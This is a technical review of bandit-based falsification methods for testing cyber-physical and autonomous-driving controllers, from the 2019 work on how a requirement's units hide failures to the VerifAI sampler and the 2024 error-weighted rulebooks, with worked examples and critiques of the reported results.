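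In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced bandit methods that make no statistical assumptions about how rewards arise. The guarantees for these methods hold even if the controller changes after every run, but they compare the search only with testing the single best scenario family the whole time. If retraining keeps moving the controller's failures from one family to another, a search can match that baseline and still miss most of them.

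## A bandit that chooses which part of a requirement to attack, 2019

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, used a bandit on requirements with two parts, such as a limit on a car's speed combined with a limit on its engine speed. Each part is an arm, and the bandit chooses which part the search tries to break next. This is meant to solve what the paper calls the scale problem, which affects robustness, the margin by which a run meets a requirement. When the two parts have different units, the margin of one can hide the margin of the other.

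### How one unit hides another

One of the paper's benchmark requirements says that for 30 seconds a car's speed must stay below 135 mph and its engine speed below 4,780 revolutions per minute (rpm). Robustness takes the minimum for "and", so a run's score is the smaller of its two worst margins. Here are two invented runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 100 mph | 125 mph |
| Top engine speed | 4,740 rpm | 4,700 rpm |
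| Speed margin | 35 | 10 |
| Engine-speed margin | 40 | 80 |
| Robustness | 35 | **10** |
| Robustness with speed in tenths of a mph | **40** | 80 |

With speed in mph, run B looks closer to failure, and a search that lowers robustness will continue from B towards higher speeds. With speed in tenths of a mph, run A looks closer, and the search works on engine speed instead. But no input to this benchmark can push the engine past 4,780 rpm, so there is no engine-speed failure to find. The choice of units can therefore affect whether the search ever reaches a failing run, even though it never changes whether a run passes, which depends only on the signs of the margins.

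The robustness of an "or" is the maximum of the robustness of its parts, so the part with the larger numbers hides the other. Suppose the car's speed must be above 20 whenever the engine runs faster than 4,000 rpm, which means that at every moment either the engine is at or below 4,000 rpm or the car's speed is above 20. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 30, the margins are 1,000 and 10, so the score for that moment is 1,000. Slowing the car to 21 leaves the score at 1,000. The car's speed starts to affect the score only when the engine is within about 10 rpm of its threshold. If the tester measures engine speed in revolutions per hour instead, the engine has to come within about a sixth of an rpm.

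Zhang and colleagues say that most industrial specifications have this conditional form, "whenever this happens, that must hold". They also note that replacing the minimum and maximum with products and sums doesn't solve the problem.

### Working on one part at a time

The 2019 method keeps the two margins apart. At each step a bandit rule picks one part of the requirement, and a stretch of hill climbing tries to lower that part's margin. (The name is the usual one for gradual improvement, although here the search goes downhill.) The hill climber is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a group of about ten candidate inputs and shifts the group towards those that gave the lowest margins. One pull of an arm moves each candidate three times and keeps the best result, which comes to about 30 simulations. The climber uses only the earlier results for the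 chosen part. The search stops at the first counterexample.

The reward is the share of the original margin that hill climbing has removed:

$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{m_i^{\max} - m_i^{\text{last}}}{m_i^{\max}}$$

Here $m_i^{\max}$ is the largest margin recorded for part $i$, normally the first one, and $m_i^{\text{last}}$ is the latest. If the speed margin has fallen from 60 to 15, the gain is 0.75. If the engine-speed margin has fallen from 1,200 to 900 rpm, the gain is 0.25. Because the units cancel, the gain is still 0.25 when the engine-speed margins are given in revolutions per hour, as 72,000 and 54,000.

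Zhang and colleagues tried two bandit rules. One was UCB1, with the bonus multiplied by an adjustable constant. The other, epsilon-greedy, picks a part at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the part with the highest average gain.

A conjunctive requirement ("this and that") is violated if either part is violated. The two hill-climbing searches, one for each part, can therefore run independently, and the bandit only chooses which one to advance next.

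A disjunctive requirement ("this or that") is harder, because both parts must fail at the same moment. When the search works on one part, it therefore looks only at the moments when the other part is already broken. Take the rule about speed and engine speed again, with an invented run:

| Time (s) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed (rpm) | 3,000 | 4,300 | 4,500 | 3,800 |
| Speed | 12 | 28 | 35 | 30 |

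A climb on the speed part uses only seconds 10 and 15, when the engine is above 4,000 rpm. The smaller speed margin at those times is 8, and the climb tries to reduce it by making the car slower while the engine is running fast. A climb on the engine part uses only second 5, when the car is slower than 20. The engine margin at that time is 1,000 rpm, and the climb tries to reduce it by raising the engine speed while the car is slow. If either margin becomes negative, the run is a counterexample to the whole requirement.

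If the engine never passes 4,000 rpm, the climb on the speed part has no moments to evaluate and so no margin to lower. The method therefore assumes that each part is easy to break alone and that breaking both at once is hard.

### The benchmarks and the results

The experiments used three models. The first is an automatic transmission, which takes throttle and brake signals and outputs vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. The second controls an engine's mixture of air and fuel. In the third, a neural network keeps a magnet floating at a set height above an electromagnet. Zhang and colleagues took 11 requirements for these models, only one of them conjunctive, and varied a constant in each to get 60 variants. They ran each search method 30 times on every variant.

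The only outside tool in the comparison was Breach, a falsification program that minimises ordinary robustness. Breach used CMA-ES too, so the comparison is mainly about how the methods treat the parts of a requirement. The table gives the average number of successful trials out of 30, with the average time in seconds in brackets:

| Requirement | Breach | Epsilon-greedy | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
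| Minimum speed in third gear | 20.2 (223) | 28.6 (106) | 29.2 (77) |
| Minimum speed in fourth gear | 20.2 (210) | 30.0 (55) | 29.4 (37) |
| Minimum engine speed in fourth gear | 29.4 (14) | 30.0 (4) | 30.0 (3) |
| Higher gear after a rise in engine speed | 25.8 (110) | 29.8 (24) | 30.0 (22) |
| Speed limit and engine-speed limit | 14.1 (366) | 28.5 (94) | 28.2 (99) |
| Higher gear after a rise in speed, first version | 22.8 (157) | 27.0 (95) | 27.0 (86) |
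| Higher gear after a rise in speed, second version | 26.6 (82) | 28.6 (50) | 29.0 (43) |
| Fuel mixture, first engine mode | 14.4 (414) | 12.0 (446) | 16.4 (390) |
| Fuel mixture, second engine mode | 18.0 (343) | 20.0 (302) | 20.0 (321) |
| Magnet position, looser tolerance | 20.8 (293) | 20.2 (320) | 22.6 (272) |
| Magnet position, tighter tolerance | 27.2 (73) | 30.0 (26) | 30.0 (27) |

Over all 60 variants, the success rate is about 72% for Breach, 87% for epsilon-greedy and 89% for UCB1. The gains are large for the transmission requirements and small for most of the others. UCB1's lead over epsilon-greedy is statistically significant but tiny.

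To test the effect of units, Zhang and colleagues took 15 of the variants, multiplied one of the model's outputs by a power of ten and adjusted the requirement to match. These are the averages for five variants of the combined speed and engine-speed limit:

| Speed multiplied by | Breach, successes out of 30 | UCB1, successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
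| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

The change of units hardly affects UCB1, but it takes Breach from nearly perfect to nearly useless. Multiplying speed by 10, as a sensible engineer might do to bring the two quantities to a similar size, made Breach much worse. Zhang and colleagues watched these searches and found that Breach was attacking the engine-speed limit, which can't be broken. Dividing speed by 100 instead made the speed margin almost always the smaller one, so Breach ignored engine speed and did as well as the bandit. Hiding one part of a requirement is harmless, even helpful, if that part can't be broken, but the tester doesn't know in advance which part that is.

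### How much the bandit itself contributes

Unlike Breach, the method keeps the margins separate and uses a bandit to choose between them. The experiments don't include a search that keeps the margins separate but alternates between the parts, so they don't measure how much the bandit adds. UCB1 and epsilon-greedy nearly tied, which suggests that the exact bandit rule matters little.

A later experiment separates the two effects, though with a different search method. Peltomäki and Porres (2022), in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained pairs of neural networks in which one network proposes tests and the other predicts their robustness. They ran 50 searches of 80 tests with each version on an artificial problem with three requirements. A single pair trained on the combined minimum found a counterexample in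 16 searches. Separate pairs for the three requirements, all trained and consulted at every step, succeeded in 39. Using only one pair per step, chosen by a bandit-like rule after a warm-up, raised this to 46. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the requirements separate. The further gain from the bandit-like rule had borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), but the rule also avoided training all three pairs at each step.

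Their rule picks a requirement at random, in proportion to how often it has had the lowest robustness in the tests so far. Comparing robustness values again depends on their units, so the scale problem can return when the rule chooses an arm. The gain used in 2019 avoids this problem.

A more basic gap in the 2019 results is that they include no comparison with random sampling. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems Using Adaptive Probabilistic Search* (2021) found that, on standard benchmarks, a fully random exploration strategy did as well as the same algorithm guided by robustness, and concluded that the field needs benchmarks that better distinguish between algorithms. Some of the 60 variants may likewise be easy for a search that uses no feedback, so beating Breach on them is weaker evidence than it looks.

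### Rewards that change as the climb slows

Zhang and colleagues define the bandit problem with fixed expected rewards, as UCB1's guarantee requires, but their reward depends on the hill climber's previous steps. This reward starts at zero, rises while progress is easy and levels off as the climb converges. They don't discuss the mismatch.

The bandit can keep choosing a climb that has levelled off, because the gain counts all progress since the start. Suppose the engine-speed margin is 500 after the first pull, drops to 15 on the second and never moves again, so its gain stays at 0.97. The speed margin is 60 after its first pull and falls by 6 with each further pull, so the twelfth pull on speed produces a counterexample. UCB1 with its standard bonus takes 63 pulls in total to get there, 51 of them on the engine, while strict alternation takes at most 24.

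This example is designed to cause trouble, and UCB1 did well on the benchmark with the unbreakable engine limit. But that result comes from experiments on a few models, and the regret theorem doesn't explain it. Rewarding only the progress made in the latest pull would remove this particular problem, but it would also abandon a search that stalls just before a steep descent.

Peltomäki and Porres compare their version of the problem to a nonstationary bandit, one whose rewards drift over time, and leave a better selection rule as an open question. The aims also differ, because regret concerns the total reward over many pulls, while this search ends with its first counterexample. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) raised a similar doubt about tree search, calling it plausible but questionable to put the lowest robustness into an upper-confidence-bound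 formula, since falsification needs to reach its goal only once.

### What carries over to driving

The 2019 experiments did not test a learned driving controller. The transmission model has no driver, and the search itself sets the throttle and brake. The only learned controller in the experiments holds up the magnet.

The scale problem carries over to driving. Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres from other vehicles and never brake harder than 8 m/s². In ordinary traffic the distance margin might be 40 and the braking margin 6, so the minimum of the two reflects only braking until another vehicle is very close. Keeping the margins separate and using a unitless gain would help with both learned and rule-based controllers.

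The inputs would have to change for a driving controller, though, because it operates the pedals itself and the search can vary only the surroundings. Elimelech and colleagues point out that a tester can't freely choose the controller's sensor readings either, since they depend on how the car moves, and recommend treating the environment as the input. In a scenario family, this means searching over the parameters. CMA-ES suits continuous parameters such as gaps and speeds, but a choice between a truck and a bicycle would have to be handled differently.

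Simulation time is a bigger obstacle. At 20 seconds per simulation, one pull of about 30 runs takes ten minutes, and a limit of 1,000 runs allows only 33 pulls. If those were divided equally between two parts, UCB1's standard bonus would still be about 0.65 for each, on a scale where the gain itself runs from 0 to 1. The bandit would mostly alternate between the parts unless one made far more progress than the other. The 2019 method also discards information that would be easy to keep, because every simulation yields the margins of both parts but each climb uses only the runs made for its own part.

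## The bandit sampler in VerifAI, 2021

Two years later, Viswanadha and colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses built a bandit that chooses the parameter values of a driving scenario, such as another car's speed or starting position. They added it to VerifAI, a toolkit that runs the whole falsification loop, and tried it on scenario families written in Scenic.

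### Scenic and VerifAI

A Scenic program describes a scenario family as a probability distribution from which a computer can draw concrete scenarios. In *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021) give a short example of a badly parked car. The program picks a spot on a visible kerb and puts a car half a metre to its left, turned 10 to 20 degrees out of line with the road, to either side with equal probability. When the ego car comes close enough, the parked car pulls out. Two "require" lines discard draws in which the parked car starts 20 metres or more away and runs in which the two cars never share a lane.

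In Scenic, the pulling-out is a behaviour, a rule that chooses an action at each time step from the simulation's current state. The ego car in this listing also has a hand-written behaviour. It follows its lane at 5 metres per second and switches to collision avoidance when anything comes within a safety distance.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presented a toolkit for analysing systems with machine-learning components, including neural networks. The tester supplies a Scenic program, a controller and a monitor, which is a function that turns the record of a run into a robustness value. A sampler picks the parameter values, the simulator runs the scenario, and VerifAI records the result in a table of counterexamples or a table of safe runs. The toolkit originally offered random and Halton sampling, along with three samplers that learn from earlier results: cross-entropy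 sampling, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. Scenic can also draw some of the random values itself, and VerifAI's samplers cannot influence those.

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) describes a use of the toolkit that predates the bandit sampler. The team tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a separate controller steers it. In about 4,000 simulations, the aircraft strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centreline 45% of the time and left the runway 9% of the time. The team traced some failures to the aircraft's own shadow, which moves with the time of day. After they retrained the network on a new dataset of the same size, the two figures fell to 17% and 0.6%.

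### Choosing a bucket for each parameter

The bandit sampler cuts each parameter's range into $N$ equal buckets and first tries every bucket once. One run uses one bucket of every parameter, so $N$ runs can be enough for this, however many parameters there are. After that it gives bucket $j$ of parameter $i$ the score

$$Q_{ij} = \hat\mu_{ij} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_{ij}}}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the number of runs that have used the bucket and $\hat\mu_{ij}$ is its observed reward, for now the share of those runs that were counterexamples. The bonus is the same as in UCB1. For each parameter separately, the sampler takes the bucket with the highest score, breaks ties at random and draws a value uniformly from within the bucket. The values together make up the next concrete scenario.

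Take an invented braking family with two parameters and three buckets each. The first three runs might go like this:

| Run | Starting gap | Deceleration of the lead car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–20 m | 4–6 m/s² | Counterexample |
| 2 | 20–30 m | 6–8 m/s² | Counterexample |
| 3 | 30–40 m | 2–4 m/s² | Pass |

Every bucket has had one run, so every bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln 3} = 1.48$. Each parameter has two buckets with a score of 2.48 and one with 1.48. Suppose the random tie-break picks a gap of 20–30 m and a deceleration of 4–6 m/s², and the controller passes. The scores for the next round are then:

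| Parameter | Bucket | Runs | Counterexamples | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10–20 m | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.67 | **2.67** |
| Gap | 20–30 m | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 1.68 |
| Gap | 30–40 m | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Deceleration | 2–4 m/s² | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Deceleration | 4–6 m/s² | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 1.68 |
| Deceleration | 6–8 m/s² | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.67 | **2.67** |

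The sampler now tests the shortest gaps with the hardest braking, a combination it has never run before. It selected the gap based on run 1 and the braking based on run 2.

This works because a shorter gap and harder braking each make the scenario more dangerous, whatever the other parameter is. It works badly when danger depends on how the values combine. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if both reach the same point at the same moment, which happens when a slow walker sets off early or a fast walker sets off late. If the sampler tries all four combinations equally often, each of the four buckets (slow, fast, early, late) has a failure rate of 50%, the same as under random sampling. The sampler may find one of the dangerous pairs and stay with it, but once it has failures from both pairs, it has no record of which speed went with which start time.

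Keeping a separate score for every combination would fix this, but it would need too many arms. Six parameters with five buckets each have 30 buckets but 15,625 combinations, so a few hundred runs would leave most combinations untested. Scoring each parameter's buckets separately also means that UCB1's guarantee no longer applies, because a bucket's failure rate shifts whenever the sampler changes its choices for the other parameters.

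All the arms here are ranges within one scenario family, so the method can't move runs from one family to another, such as from left turns to cut-ins. In the experiments, every family got the same amount of time.

### Proportions or raw counts

It isn't clear what $\hat\mu$ was in practice. Viswanadha and colleagues describe it in the text as the proportion of counterexamples found in a bucket, which is how the example above treats it, but their step-by-step listing adds up the counterexamples without dividing by the number of runs. VerifAI's own guide, *Multi-Objective Falsification*, says only that the sampler uses the upper-confidence-bound algorithm.

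The two versions would behave differently. After 1,000 runs, a bucket that has been sampled once has a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln 1000} = 3.72$. A proportion can't exceed 1, so under the first version every bucket keeps being sampled. Under the second, a bucket with four counterexamples scores more than 4, so for the rest of a 1,000-run search it outscores any bucket whose only run was a pass. If the controller fails half the time in a bucket, the sampler needs only about eight runs there to find four counterexamples. It would then not return to a bucket with one pass during that search, even if every other scenario in that bucket would fail. UCB1's proof also requires rewards between 0 and 1, and raw counts can exceed 1.

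### Cross-entropy sampling

The main alternative to the bandit sampler was VerifAI's existing cross-entropy sampler, and Viswanadha and colleagues call the bandit a more robust version of it. Cross-entropy sampling draws scenarios from a probability distribution and repeatedly shifts that distribution towards the values that gave the worst runs. Like the bandit sampler, VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler uses separate buckets for each parameter.

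In a simple example, five buckets each start with a probability of 20%. After each counterexample, the sampler multiplies all five probabilities by 0.9 and adds the freed 10 percentage points to the bucket that produced it. One counterexample raises that bucket's probability to 28%. Ten in the same bucket raise it to 72%, and twenty raise it to 90%, which leaves about 2.4% for each of the others.

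This rule gives no extra weight to buckets the sampler has rarely tried. An early failure makes the sampler more likely to choose the same bucket again, more runs there produce more failures, and the other buckets are chosen less often even if they are just as dangerous. VerifAI gives this sensitivity to the first few results as the reason for adding the bandit sampler. The bandit sampler still has the weakness with matched values because it, too, treats each parameter separately.

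### Seven scenario families in CARLA

The main experiment used seven families based on the NHTSA crash types. Each configuration ran for 30 minutes in CARLA, with each run limited to about 30 seconds. The requirement was the 5-metre distance between centres described earlier. The table shows the gain from using five parallel simulation processes instead of one. The last column gives the parallel-to-serial ratio of the widths of the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate.

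| Scenario family | Speed-up | Interval width ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns left across the ego car's path | 3.96 | 0.51 |
| Ego car turns left across an oncoming car's path | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| Ego car overtakes and returns to its lane | 3.87 | 0.48 |
| Another car overtakes the ego car | 4.27 | 0.53 |
| Ego car tries to overtake, but the leading car speeds up | 2.73 | 0.61 |
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the ego car | 3.26 | 0.56 |
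| Pedestrian crosses in front of the ego car and another car | 5.04 | 0.44 |

The speed-up is measured in completed runs, and some runs end early when a set condition is met. That is why the speed-up varies between families, and probably why five processes could complete slightly more than five times as many runs. The intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the number of runs, as expected. A narrower interval only means a more precise estimate of the failure rate, although Viswanadha and colleagues liken it to doubling the coverage of the search space.

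With parallel runs, the bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton sampling and slightly fewer than cross-entropy sampling. The team reports no repeated searches, so a small difference between two samplers in one half-hour search could easily be chance. They also report that the bandit sampler spread its tests more widely than cross-entropy sampling did, but they judged this by eye from a plot of the sampled points and give no number.

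The 5-metre rule makes the counterexample counts harder to interpret. In three of the seven families, one car overtakes another or tries to, and even a safe overtake can break the rule. Many of the counterexamples in those families may therefore be ordinary driving, so a sampler that finds more of them has not necessarily found more cases of dangerous driving.

The paper also doesn't name the controller under test. Its descriptions of the scenario families prescribe what the ego car does, such as changing lanes to pass a vehicle and then returning, as a Scenic script for the ego car would. According to ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems*, a guide to a later benchmark, Scenic's built-in driver is rule-based, so the 2021 controller probably was too. Either way, the experiment compares samplers and gives no evidence about learned driving.

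### Rulebooks and five requirements at once

A tester usually has several requirements, and some matter more than others. In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed writing these priorities as a rulebook, a graph in which each requirement is a node and an arrow from one to another means that the first is more important. The arrows may not form a loop. Two requirements with no path of arrows between them are unranked, so a tester doesn't have to decide, for example, whether leaving the lane is worse than braking too hard.

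The sampler uses the rulebook to decide which of two runs is the more serious counterexample. Let $\rho_i(x)$ be the robustness of run $x$ on requirement $i$. Run $x_1$ counts as at least as serious as run $x_2$ if

$$\forall i:\ \rho_i(x_2) < \rho_i(x_1)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists j:\ j \text{ is more important than } i \text{ and } \rho_j(x_1) < \rho_j(x_2)$$

In words, for every requirement on which $x_2$ did worse, $x_1$ did worse on a more important one. VerifAI's example code has five requirements, numbered 0 to 4. Requirement 0 ranks above 2, requirement 1 ranks above 3, and both 2 and 3 rank above 4. A run that breaks only requirement 0 is more serious than one that breaks both 2 and 4. But it can't be ranked against a run that breaks only requirement 1, and the sampler keeps both.

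The sampler reduces each run to a list of the requirements it broke. It keeps the most serious lists and counts how many runs in each bucket produced each one. When a run produces a more serious list, the sampler deletes any lists less serious than the new one, along with their counts. A bucket with twelve minor failures can therefore drop to a count of zero when the search finds a worse failure in another bucket.

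Because the lists record only whether a run broke each requirement, the scale problem from the 2019 work can't arise. But a near miss counts the same as a comfortable pass, so the sampler has no guidance until the first violation. The rulebook is also fixed for the whole search, a limitation that a 2024 revision removed.

Viswanadha and colleagues tested this at a four-way intersection. The ego car and several other vehicles start at random positions, drive towards the intersection and go straight on or turn. There were five requirements, one for each of five vehicles, and each said that the ego car must stay at least 5 metres from that vehicle. The table shows how many of them the bandit managed to break together:

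| Rulebook | One process | Five processes |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All five ranked in a line | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partly ranked | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

None of the vehicles matters more than the others, so the ranking here only serves to help the search. Without it, the sampler can hold up to ten lists that don't outrank one another, such as all the pairs of vehicles, and each list steers it towards different buckets. Ranking all five in order means there is always exactly one most serious list for the search to build on. However, a run that breaks only the first requirement then outranks a run that breaks the other four, so the sampler would discard its credit for the second run.

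The team also tested cross-entropy sampling with a combined requirement, under which a run counted as unsafe only if it broke all five requirements at once. The sampler found no counterexamples. This result is little help in comparing the two samplers, because under the combined requirement neither would get any feedback until it had found a counterexample. The test does support giving credit for partial success, but the paper reports only one outcome for each setting, and a difference of one requirement could be luck.

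### The IEEE challenge and Apollo

In the same year, the team entered the IEEE Autonomous Driving AI Test Challenge, a competition for testing driving software. Viswanadha and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0, an open-source autopilot, in the LG SVL simulator. Apollo combines neural networks, used mainly to recognise other road users and predict their movements, with a largely hand-engineered planner. A failure in these tests could therefore come from a learned part, a rule-based part or the connection between them.

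The team wrote ten scenario families and set four requirements. The ego car had to keep the usual 5-metre separation, travel at least 11 metres, and stay within half a metre of its lane's centre on average. The fourth requirement, on time to collision, was that the two vehicles be at least 2 seconds away from coming within 5 metres of each other if both kept their current velocities. The team ran each family for 30 minutes with Halton sampling and 30 minutes with the bandit.

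The entry also puts a number on how well the tests covered each family, which the main paper doesn't. Imagine a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every tested point in the parameter space. The coverage figure is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the balls fill the whole space, so a large value means a large untested hole. The team approximated it on a grid and used only the continuous parameters chosen by VerifAI. These are the results for the distance requirement:

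| Scenario family | Halton: violations / runs | Bandit: violations / runs | Halton: $\varepsilon$ | Bandit: $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change or merge | 52 / 52 | 56 / 56 | – | – |
| Following a car | 9 / 56 | 11 / 53 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Parallel parking | 51 / 51 | 52 / 52 | – | – |
| School bus | 55 / 60 | 56 / 60 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Encroaching oncoming car | 30 / 76 | 47 / 53 | 0.9 | 50.0 |
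| Pedestrian crossing | 54 / 61 | 50 / 60 | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Oncoming car turns left | 0 / 61 | 0 / 58 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Left turn, car from the side | 0 / 57 | 0 / 56 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Right turn, car from the side | 0 / 55 | 0 / 53 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Left turn, pedestrian crossing | 5 / 60 | 0 / 58 | 8.1 | 31.1 |

Across all ten families, the ego car came too close in 43% of the Halton runs and 49% of the bandit runs. The difference comes entirely from the encroaching-car family, without which both figures are 44%. Viswanadha and colleagues explain that in many families the violations were spread roughly evenly over the parameter space, so an adaptive sampler had nothing to learn. In several families the requirement was also nearly impossible to meet. For example, a car can hardly parallel park without coming within 5 metres of the centre of a parked car.

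In the encroaching-car family, where failures were concentrated, the bandit raised the share of violations from 39% to 89% but left an untested gap more than 50 times as wide. In the last family, Halton sampling found five violations and the bandit found none. If all 118 runs had been equally likely to produce a violation, all five would have fallen among the Halton runs about 3% of the time. Since this is one result out of ten families, it is only weak evidence that the bandit missed a dangerous region.

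The team suspects that the bandit left holes because it had too few runs. That is hard to reconcile with a sampler that uses proportions, because the bonus dominates when runs are few. Suppose a parameter has five buckets, one of which always produces a failure while the others never do. After 55 runs, a sampler using proportions would still have tried each of the other four about four times. Raw counts would narrow the search much faster, which would better explain the holes, but proportions better explain the wide spread in the CARLA experiment.

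Neither version readily explains the family with the oncoming car turning left. No run there broke any of the four requirements, so the results gave no basis for favoring one bucket over another, yet the bandit's hole was nine times as wide as Halton's. One possible cause is an omission in the published steps. Read literally, they add the first run's list to an empty record even if that run broke no requirement, and passing runs would then earn credit until the first violation.

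The entry is more useful for the faults it revealed in Apollo. The car sometimes got stuck at stop signs and didn't complete its turn, and at other times stopped far beyond the white line at an intersection. It also failed to stop for pedestrians, even though Apollo's own display showed them. In the car-following scenarios, the team found a few dozen runs in which Apollo hit the car in front, whereas many violations of the 5-metre rule involved no collision. Some of the failures to travel 11 metres came from the test set-up, because the interface sometimes failed to send Apollo its route and the car barely moved.

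## Bandit search under driving rules with changing priorities, 2024

The 2021 sampler uses one fixed order of priority for the whole of a run. In 2024 a Berkeley team that included two of its authors removed this restriction. Chang, Xu and colleagues, in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, let the priorities change partway through a run and also rewrote the bandit's score. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines run by software.)

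### An obstruction in the lane

In the paper's running example, a car approaches a stalled vehicle or a roadwork barrier in its own lane, with no other traffic about. One rule requires a safe distance from the obstruction, and another requires the car to stay in its lane. To get past, the car has to cross the centreline and break the lane rule. (It could also stop and break neither, since no rule requires progress.)

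Crossing the centreline of an empty road is harmless compared with hitting a barrier, so avoidance comes first near the obstruction. Farther back, the car has no reason to be in the other lane yet, and the lane rule comes first. With $d_c$ for the distance at which the priorities swap, the run has three stages:

| Stage | Distance to the obstruction | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | At least $d_c$ | Stay in lane, then avoid the obstruction |
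| Passing | Less than $d_c$ | Avoid the obstruction, then stay in lane |
| Afterwards | At least $d_c$ again | Stay in lane |

Chang and colleagues call a rulebook dynamic if both its rules and their order can change with the state of the simulation. A run then passes through a sequence of ordinary rulebooks.

The division into stages matters more here than the swap. As long as $d_c$ exceeds the safe distance, a car on the approach can't yet be too close to the obstruction, so the rank of the avoidance rule makes no difference there. But a single fixed rulebook counts every crossing of the line the same, even though every car that gets past the obstruction has to cross it. With separate stages, the search can distinguish a crossing made far too early from one that the car needs.

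### Two faults in the 2021 sampler

One fault of the 2021 sampler is that it deletes its credit for less serious runs whenever it finds a more serious one. Suppose there are five rules in strict order, with $r_5$ at the top, and the search finds several runs that break $r_1$ to $r_4$, then one that breaks only $r_5$. Chang and colleagues object that the sampler must then rediscover the buckets that led to the four lower violations. Going by the steps that Viswanadha and colleagues published, the problem is worse, because a run outranked by a list on record earns no credit, and so further runs that break only the lower four rules earn none.

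The other fault is that every credited run adds one to the counts of its buckets, however serious its violations. When the record holds several unranked lists, a run that breaks one rule can receive as much credit as a run that breaks three. This description also supports the view that the 2021 sampler used raw counts rather than proportions.

### Error weights and error values

The repair gives each rule an error weight that depends on $m_r$, the number of rules that rank below it. A run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks:

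$$w_r = 2^{m_r}, \qquad e = \sum_{r\ \text{broken}} w_r$$

For the five ranked rules, the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A run that breaks the lower four rules scores $8+4+2+1 = 15$, and a run that breaks only the top rule scores 16. The error value works like a binary number with one digit per rule (01111 and 10000), so each rule outweighs all those below it combined. The second run still ranks higher, but both now get a large reward. The buckets that produced each run keep their credit, and the search has some chance of combining those buckets into a run that breaks all five rules and scores 31.

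Rules of equal rank get equal weights. If one rule ranks above two equal ones, with a fourth at the bottom, the weights are 8, 2, 2 and 1. Whenever a rulebook ranks one list of broken rules above another, the error values put them in the same order. They also order pairs that the rulebook does not rank. For example, VerifAI's example rulebook with five requirements does not rank a run that breaks only requirement 0 against one that breaks 1 and 3, but their error values are 4 and 6.

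The weights also depend on how many rules the tester writes. Suppose keeping away from a pedestrian ranks above keeping away from one vehicle, which ranks above two other rules. The pedestrian rule then has a weight of 8. If there are four vehicles, each with its own distance rule, that weight rises to 64, although the pedestrian is in no more danger.

As with the 2021 lists, an error value depends only on which rules a run breaks. Under a rule that requires a 5-metre gap, passing another vehicle at 4.9 metres therefore earns the same reward as hitting it.

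### The revised score

For every bucket of each parameter, the sampler now keeps two running totals. $E$ starts at 0 and grows by the run's error value $e$ each time the sampler uses the bucket. $C$ starts at 1 and grows by $e_{\max}$, the error value of a run that breaks every rule. The score is

$$Q = R + \sqrt{\delta}\,T, \qquad R = \frac{E}{C}, \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{C}}$$

where $t$ is the number of the current run and $\delta$ is a constant that the tester chooses. $R$ is close to the bucket's average error value as a share of the maximum.

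This invented example uses the five ranked rules, one parameter and $\delta = 2$. Six runs are complete, and the last one scored 16.

| Starting gap | Error values | 2021 count | $E$ | $C$ | $R$ | Bonus | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 15, 15, 0 | 0 | 30 | 94 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 20–30 m | 16 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.35 | **0.85** |
| 30–40 m | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 63 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

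Both samplers would choose the middle bucket next. The new score ranks the shortest gaps second, whereas the 2021 sampler would rank them last because their count is back to zero and they have had the most runs.

The formula uses the total $C$ for two conflicting purposes. In $R$, dividing by a multiple of $e_{\max}$ correctly keeps the average between 0 and 1. In $T$, the same total replaces the number of runs, so the bonus shrinks as if each visit to a bucket had supplied 31 independent results instead of one.

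With $\delta = 2$ the formula looks like UCB1, but with five ranked rules the bonus is about $\sqrt{31} \approx 5.6$ times smaller. At $t = 300$, a bucket whose only run broke no rule scores 0.60, compared with 3.38 under UCB1. It would not get a second run while any other bucket for that parameter averaged more than 60% of the maximum error value. To restore UCB1's bonus, the tester would need to set $\delta$ to $2 \times 31 = 62$.

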